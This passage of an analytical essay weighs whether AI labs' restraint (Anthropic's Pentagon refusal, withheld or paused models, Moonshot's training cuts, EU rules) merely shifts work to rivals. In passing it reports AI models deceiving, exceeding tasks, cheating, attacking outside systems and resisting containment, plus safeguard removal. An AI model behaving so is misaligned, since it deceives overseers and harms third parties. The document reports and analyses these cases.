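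Anthropic's refusal probably helped tighten OpenAI's terms. Sam Altman had told employees before the deadline that OpenAI would seek the same two limits, so it might have asked for something similar anyway. But the explicit ban on using purchased data came only after several days of public criticism, and Altman admitted that the rush to sign had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new language but not yet formally signed it. Tighter terms lower *r*₂, the rival's risk in the break-even rule. The refusal does not seem to have had the same effect on Google, which accepted "any lawful government purpose" weeks later.

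The rule needs one more term here, because the Pentagon took away far more than Anthropic had refused. Let *A* be the two refused uses and *B* the ordinary military work that Anthropic was happy to do. If all of *B* moves to rivals, the change in total risk is

*A*(*d·r*₂ − *r*₁) + *B*(*b*₂ − *b*₁),

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the expected harm per unit of ordinary work at Anthropic and at its rivals. If the Pentagon really has no plans for the two refused uses, *A* is zero and the refusal prevented no immediate harm. Its effect then depends entirely on whether the rivals handle ordinary military work more or less safely than Anthropic did. Independent ratings disagree on whether OpenAI or Anthropic is more careful but put xAI well below both. The second term could therefore be positive or negative, depending largely on how much of the work goes to xAI.

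If the Pentagon now or later wants the uses Anthropic refused, the first term matters more. The refusal then reduces risk only if the other suppliers' limits hold or their models are less dangerous in those roles than Claude would have been. Google and xAI have agreed to any lawful use, so the Pentagon could probably find a willing supplier.

### Resignations and letters

Two senior OpenAI employees announced within nine days of the deal that they were resigning. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, said she was leaving over the contract because OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left for Anthropic.

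Schwarzer's reasons were less specific. In the post that Low reproduced from the Wall Street Journal, Schwarzer praised Anthropic's talent and "research taste" as well as its values, and said he wanted to return to hands-on research. Many of the people he most trusted had joined Anthropic over the previous couple of years, well before the dispute. He resigned only four days after OpenAI's deal, and a move at that level probably takes longer to arrange. The deal may have settled his decision or just coincided with it.

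Two resignations are too few to measure a trend. A lab with 2,000 employees and 20% annual turnover loses nearly eight people in an ordinary week, and most of them don't say publicly why they left. Journalists also had more reason than usual that week to report a resignation over principle, while engineers who joined OpenAI to work on defence would have attracted little notice. To detect an effect, we would need monthly counts of moves between the labs before and after February 27, and preferably a comparison with labs that had no part in the dispute. Anthropic was already winning far more people from OpenAI than it lost, so even a run of further departures might only continue that pattern.

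Many more people signed letters. The one supporting Anthropic had more than 330 signatures from Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees by the morning of the deadline, and nearly 900 from Google and OpenAI employees by March 10. The signatories urged both companies to refuse the same two uses and wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". More than 100 Google workers sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar limits on Gemini. Dean and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

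This support was genuine, but most signatories gave up much less than they would have by resigning, and their support did not change the outcome. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, and Google signed later. The letter's strategy required every capable supplier to refuse. It would have failed even if both companies had refused, because xAI, the least careful of the four, had already accepted and had no reason to join them.

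### Customers and revenue

Claude reached first place in Apple's US app chart, overtaking ChatGPT for the first time. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) also reported a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls, and The Decoder described users who cancelled their accounts and switched to Claude. In this case, users moved to the company that had shown restraint. But the chart ranks apps by recent downloads, so it doesn't show how many of the new users stayed or paid.

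Business customers were more nervous, and more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

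Even $2 billion would be 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year, so most of the feared loss would have come from punishment for refusing rather than from losing one customer to a rival. Scott Alexander, quoted by Semafor, estimated that defence contracts made up perhaps 5% of Anthropic's business.

The larger loss was a forecast, and in March the Northern District of California suspended many of the measures expected to cause it. When the government later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, the court replied that the rise reflected the protection its order had provided. The valuation also doesn't show how much business Anthropic lost or gained through the dispute, because the whole industry was growing rapidly.

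### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models.

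The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was considering a separate designation under a broader 2018 law on government purchasing. In April, it declined to suspend that designation, weighing the country's being at war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25, it upheld the designation 2–1. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, even if it can't reach the old ones.

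Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and "being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling makes rivals less likely to copy Anthropic's restraint, and they would be more likely to take over the work the next time a lab refuses.

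On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory would not return the work to Anthropic, because Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and it has now chosen others.

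### Why the contract and the staff moved differently

A single customer, the Pentagon, decided what happened to the contract. It wanted the terms Anthropic had refused, had other companies ready to accept them, and would not buy Claude for only part of the work. Once it decided, nearly all the work was bound to move elsewhere, including work Anthropic had no objection to.

Thousands of people decide separately where to work, and few of them needed Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. The lost contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, and the refusal made the company's stated values more believable because Anthropic had risked much more than the contract to defend them. A refusal that carries such a risk is better evidence that an employer can be trusted than the charity message in Burbano's first experiment. The dispute plausibly helped Anthropic recruit for this reason, but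 Schwarzer's move and the letters are far from enough to prove it.

The refusal also did nothing to slow Anthropic's research, since it limited only how one customer could use Claude. On April 7, less than six weeks after refusing Hegseth's terms, Anthropic announced its new Mythos model, and news outlets soon reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Researchers who admired the refusal could therefore join Anthropic without giving up work at the frontier.

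## AI models held back or delayed by their makers

A lab risks its technical lead more directly by holding back a finished model or pausing training than by turning down a customer. How much it loses depends on how quickly a rival can build something similar. In 2026, the leading labs delayed models or training for weeks at a time, while the least careful labs were months behind them.

### GPT-2 and its copies

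In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

Others copied it in less time than that. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had built a model of the same size and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their full-size model on August 22, all at once rather than in stages as OpenAI was doing. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

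Displacement was therefore close to complete after six months. It did OpenAI little harm, since the company built GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large, the following year. The copies don't seem to have done much damage either. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduates could not afford to copy a frontier model today, so a lab that holds one back mainly has to worry about other labs matching it.

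### Who led in 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of a model's general ability. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into months. The table lists the models that reached the top from March 2026 onwards. The last three entries draw on two Epoch AI publications from November, *The Epoch Brief* and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

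| Date (2026) | Model | Index | Limits since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 158.6 | – |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from April 7 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview until it had Fable 5 ready |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 169 | The US government took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days; OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training |
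| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 174 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | – |

The lead moved only between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades from the Future of Life Institute. xAI, which received a failing grade, scored 153.9 with Grok 4.5 on July 8, about seven months after OpenAI had passed that level. The Chinese lab Moonshot, which the institute did not grade, reached 157.3 with Kimi K3 on July 16, about four months after OpenAI. Either leader could therefore have stopped for several weeks without xAI or Moonshot overtaking it, though it could easily have fallen behind the other leader.

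The index's margins of error are wide enough that GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were effectively tied. It also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses whatever a lab is holding back.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write code to exploit them, all without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, so the restraint was voluntary.

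OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and some observers thought it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes this impression partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Across about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, the version that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The 90% ranges overlap (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months), but OpenAI had probably not caught up.

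OpenAI may have caught up with Anthropic by July. Nolan reported that US officials decided OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. OpenAI released it on July 9, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is about half the time it took to copy GPT-2, even though the newer models were far more expensive to build.

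OpenAI does not seem to have been much less careful with cyber skills. By June, it too was giving only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its most capable cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

On June 9, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. When Fable 5 users ask for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, their requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Only selected partners can use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of the model's abilities and still can't use the most dangerous ones.

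The delay gave defenders time to fix their software, and the programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction was necessary for that reason. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of this increase may have come from funding rather than a better model, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

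The break-even rule leaves out this benefit of delay, because it treats a rival's release in July as if it had happened in April. Suppose that defenders fix a share *p* of the relevant flaws before the rival's model arrives. The rival's harm then falls to (1 − *p*)*r*₂ per unit, and restraint lowers total risk when

*d* < *r*₁/[(1 − *p*)*r*₂].

If defenders fix a quarter of the flaws, restraint helps even if all the activity moves to the rival, as long as the rival is less than a third riskier. Nobody has estimated that share, and it would be close to zero for harms that defenders can't prepare for.

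### Three weeks without Fable

The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. The government imposed the withdrawal, so it was not restraint by Anthropic. But customers lost access just as they would have in a voluntary withdrawal. The episode could therefore show whether they switch to a rival and whether they come back.

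There seem to be no public figures for how many did either. Such figures might not be very informative anyway, because few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Customers could also stay with Anthropic, which kept selling its other models and launched Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30. Those who needed a model about as capable as Fable 5 could buy GPT-5.5 Pro, which was less than a point behind it on Epoch's index. A better test would compare companies that had used Fable 5 heavily with similar companies that used only older Claude models, week by week, before and after the withdrawal.

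No model beat Fable 5's score while it was off the market, so Anthropic kept its lead, and Fable 5 stayed at the top of the index until September. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 eight days after Fable 5 returned. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* noted that OpenAI had named several benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 did better than Fable, but Epoch scored GPT-5.6 slightly lower overall. If the withdrawal had lasted another month, customers would have had a stronger reason to leave.

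The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5 was dangerous. The National Security Agency reportedly judged that users could remove some of its safeguards. According to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, Anthropic replied that the removal method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 could do the same work without any such method. If so, the withdrawal removed little risk, because anyone who wanted that kind of help could still get it from OpenAI.

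Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers. Because the restraint now covered OpenAI too, the company had less opportunity to benefit from Anthropic's absence than if Anthropic had stopped alone.

### OpenAI's pause in August

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before letting it resume. On August 7, the company told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required.

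On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller training runs had resumed but the largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

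OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling it a "generational leap". Despite the pause, GPT-6 Astra had a large lead over Fable 5, which was less than three months old. Astra scored about 6.5 points higher, which is between five and six months of progress at the usual pace.

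OpenAI might have released Astra sooner without the pause, but its main rival, Anthropic, had slowed down as well. On August 14, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the two companies on that basis. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents of its own in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

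Both companies paused in response to accidents in their own testing, and neither made its pause depend on the other's, so the episode is weak evidence that one lab will copy another. It also can't show what happens when a lab pauses while its closest rival continues at full speed.

OpenAI used part of the delay to make Astra safer. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards switched off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack systems outside its task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also credits several long-running research projects, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the pause. To the extent that the pause helped, it lowered OpenAI's own risk per unit, *r*₁,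 for later customers.

The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several people in senior safety and ethics roles had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. This is one outsider's opinion, and it may apply only to safety researchers. The pause lasted two weeks, and smaller experiments continued for part of that time, so it would have given the people who train the models little reason to become impatient.

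### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model OpenAI gave up was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

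Six weeks later, Anthropic took the lead with Fable 5.2. In the benchmark results on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra on every general test with scores for both, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, trailed on both coding tests. Anthropic chose those tests, but Epoch's index also put Fable 5.2 five points ahead. By November 17, Epoch had found OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

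OpenAI was therefore clearly behind for about a week. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may not have caused even that gap, because nobody outside the company knows whether the model would have outscored Fable 5.2. OpenAI presumably lost some sales in October and early November, when customers who wanted a better model than GPT-6 Astra had to wait or look elsewhere.

The lab that took the lead also had the institute's highest grade. By Gray Swan's measure, however, Fable 5.2 cheats more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the customers who switched that week did not necessarily get a better-behaved model, though they avoided one that OpenAI considered too deceptive to sell.

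### What Moonshot left out of Kimi

Moonshot limited its model's hacking skills instead of withholding the model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

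Despite the sacrifice, the model led all models with public weights on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A general ranking gives limited weight to hacking, so a developer can probably remove some of that skill without losing many ordinary customers. People who want the skill may choose another model, but no public evidence shows how many have.

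Moonshot's decision matters more than a similar one by OpenAI or Anthropic would, because Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. It can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers or cut off those who misuse it, so leaving skills out of training is one of its few means of control. Someone with enough computing power could still train some of the missing skill back in, and a model that scores 81% already puts a lot of hacking ability in public hands.

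### Keeping a model inside the lab

A lab can keep using a model it doesn't sell, so withholding a product is very different from halting research. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. That was six weeks before the company announced the model and fifteen weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that in September, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

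A lab that withholds a product loses revenue and feedback from users, and it may lose the people who built the product, as Google did with LaMDA. But it can still use the model to write code, run experiments and train a successor. A lab that halts research loses that help too. We therefore expect withholding a product to reduce a lab's technical lead much less than halting a training run for the same amount of time.

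The safety benefit is smaller for the same reason. Withholding a product can prevent harm by customers, but not harm the model causes inside the lab or by escaping from it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which comes closer to halting research. The company also introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before staff can use them.

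On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

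In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him but added that he believed the company was trying its best.

A lab would accept an internal-only policy more easily than an end to training, because this would protect its technical lead. But the policy would do less to reduce the risk that most worries these employees, losing control of the models. Customers would buy the best model still on sale, possibly from a less careful company, and the lab would have less revenue for safety work.

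If both leading labs kept their best models to themselves, public rankings would no longer show which lab was ahead, and each might push harder for fear that it had fallen behind. But secrecy could also reduce the danger, as it sometimes does in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

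## AI and data rules in Europe and California

A government that restrains AI work can lose that work to foreign rivals, or the companies it regulates can move somewhere with looser rules. There is little evidence so far that companies move because of European or Californian rules, though critics often warn that they will. Europe's data protection law probably reduced investment in European start-ups and delayed some AI products. But a company can rarely escape European rules by moving, and California's frontier labs have stayed despite warnings that a safety law would drive talent away.

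### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. The sudden ban, which lasted until late April, let economists compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data on about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. During the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release software. Other measures of their output did not change significantly, and releases soon recovered.

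A larger study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), then replaced this one. It followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Instead, it found no significant change in overall output, although Italians were about a third less likely to close a reported problem on a given day. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they struggled to correct. The effect on output is still uncertain, because *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the ban reduced Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%.

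There is better evidence that people looked for ways around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. These figures don't show how many people reached ChatGPT, and many employers prohibit such tools. But programmers could also switch to Bard, Claude or GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology but that the ban did not cover.

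Much of the stopped activity may therefore have continued, often with the same company's models. In the break-even rule, this means a high *d* but an *r*₂ close to *r*₁, so the ban probably neither prevented nor added much harm while it lasted. It had a more lasting effect on OpenAI, which had to address the regulator's concerns before Italy would restore access. The company added age checks and let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

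### Venture deals after the GDPR

Italy acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. It limits how companies collect and use personal data, and regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their global revenue.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR enforcement began. In the first four months, weekly deals in EU start-ups fell by 17.6% relative to American ones. With almost a year of data, the estimated fall in monthly deals was 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separated deals by the lead investor's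 nationality.

| Deals in EU start-ups | Change relative to US start-ups | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All | −26.1% | INFORMS |
| Data-related start-ups | −31% | INFORMS |
| Early-stage deals | −34% | INFORMS |
| Led by American investors | −20.6% | Jia and colleagues, 2025 |
| Led by European investors | −13.0%, not statistically significant | Jia and colleagues, 2025 |

American investors seem to have turned towards companies closer to home, but they kept investing in Europe. Deals with both European and American investors became about 37% more likely, mostly because Americans joined rounds led by European investors.

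These figures can't give us *d*, even though they look like displacement. The United States is both the comparison group and the most likely destination for the money, so a deal that moved there from Europe counts twice. Suppose Europe had 100 deals and America 200, roughly the proportions in the later study. If Europe lost 26 deals and none of them moved, the relative fall would be 26%. If Europe lost only 19 and all of them moved to America, the totals would be 81 and 219, and the relative fall would again be 26%. The same result is therefore consistent with a displacement rate of zero or one.

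If all 19 deals had moved to America, Europe's fall relative to countries other than America would have been only 19%, smaller than its fall relative to America. The 2021 study instead found similar falls against both groups, including about 31% against each for data-related start-ups. This suggests that many of the deals didn't happen anywhere, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out that some moved.

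### Apps from inside and outside Europe

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tests more directly whether a company could escape the GDPR by being based elsewhere. The study tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time enforcement began, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%.

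Apps from developers inside and outside the EU disappeared at similar rates in the year after the GDPR took effect. The rate was 42.1% for EU developers and ranged from 37.7% to 50% for developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The law covers anyone who processes EU residents' personal data, so a developer in Tel Aviv with European users has much the same duties as one in Berlin.

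Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) thought that many of the apps were lost to a purge by Google rather than to the GDPR. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, nearly two months before enforcement began. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. A purge by Google would also explain why the losses were so similar across countries, so those losses are weaker evidence of the law's reach than they appear.

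The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's purge, because new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The GDPR therefore probably discouraged some development, but there is no sign that it gave developers outside Europe an advantage.

### The Brussels effect

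The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow around the world. The effect is strongest when the market is too large to give up, the regulator can enforce strict rules, and a company finds it cheaper to run one version of its product than several. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave the EU, such as its 450 million consumers, rather than to factories or investment funds, which can.

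A company will keep selling in the EU as long as its annual profit there, before compliance costs, exceeds the cost of complying. If it makes €200 million a year and compliance costs €20 million, it complies. Moving its engineers from Paris to San Francisco changes neither figure, so the rule gives it no reason to move them. If the rule applied only to work done in Paris, leaving would save €20 million a year. The EU's carbon border charge uses the same principle, since it charges importers of certain goods for the emissions from producing them, much as a separate scheme charges European producers.

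The EU AI Act, which regulates AI according to its risks, also depends on market access. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November, the Commission was questioning two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) is a guide for organisations outside the EU preparing for the law, with evidence from four African countries.

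But a company can comply in Europe without changing what it does elsewhere. Apple, for example, left its new Siri AI off European iPhones and iPads. A lab can also keep a model inside the company or offer it only to selected partners, which gives the EU less leverage. The EU had to wait three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The Brussels effect therefore weakens the incentive to move, but it doesn't give the EU control over everything a foreign lab builds.

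### Late products and a delayed law

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the best evidence on delayed launches, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% arrived later than in the United States or not at all, as did 7% in Britain. GovAI attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them.

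Most delays did not keep Europeans from the best model available. The only exception in the EU was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build applications with it from the first day. Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe, although the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. GovAI's data end before the Commission could enforce those duties, so they can't show how companies respond to the threat of fines.

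*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, still thinks policymakers should consider the risk of delays when they design AI rules. But a late launch in Europe is different from a lab leaving Europe. All four companies already had their headquarters in the United States, and they kept developing the models while Europeans waited. The delay would raise risk only if customers chose a more dangerous product in the meantime, and nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

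Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected American companies of delaying products to make a political point. Some products were late for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for the missing Siri features. Meta's social media app Threads arrived in the EU five months late in 2023, probably because of privacy concerns, according to Euronews (2025).

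Smaller companies report more trouble. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* described a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or weakened features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. A survey by ACT, a trade group for app developers, found that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and Britain had faced launch delays. We can't tell from these answers how much was due to the AI Act rather than older laws, and the Act isn't law in Britain.

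In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, used such complaints to argue that the EU should "stop the clock" on the rules for two years. They said overlapping and unclear rules were making it harder to compete. Companies were also waiting for the technical standards meant to show them how to comply.

In June 2026, the EU partly agreed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval. According to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, the start date for rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for rules on AI in products such as machinery and toys moved to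 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier labs, stayed in force.

Critics objected to the postponement for different reasons. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argued beforehand that a delay would damage the EU's credibility as a rule-setter without giving it the scale, capital or technological independence it needs to compete. Funcas is more persuasive on displacement, because many of Europe's disadvantages predate the AI Act.

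### Pay, capital and computing power

Europe was losing technology companies long before it regulated AI. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The AI Act can't explain those moves, since it entered into force in August 2024, but the GDPR could have influenced some of the later ones.

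The supply of venture capital is a more obvious reason. Over the past decade, venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Jia and colleagues also note that since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, while the EU has had only 11. A founder who needs several billion dollars to train models would therefore have reason to look to America even if the laws were identical.

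Researchers face similar incentives. Engineers generally earn much less in Paris or Berlin than in San Francisco, and they have less computing power to work with. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset, China had 15%, and all other countries combined had about 10%.

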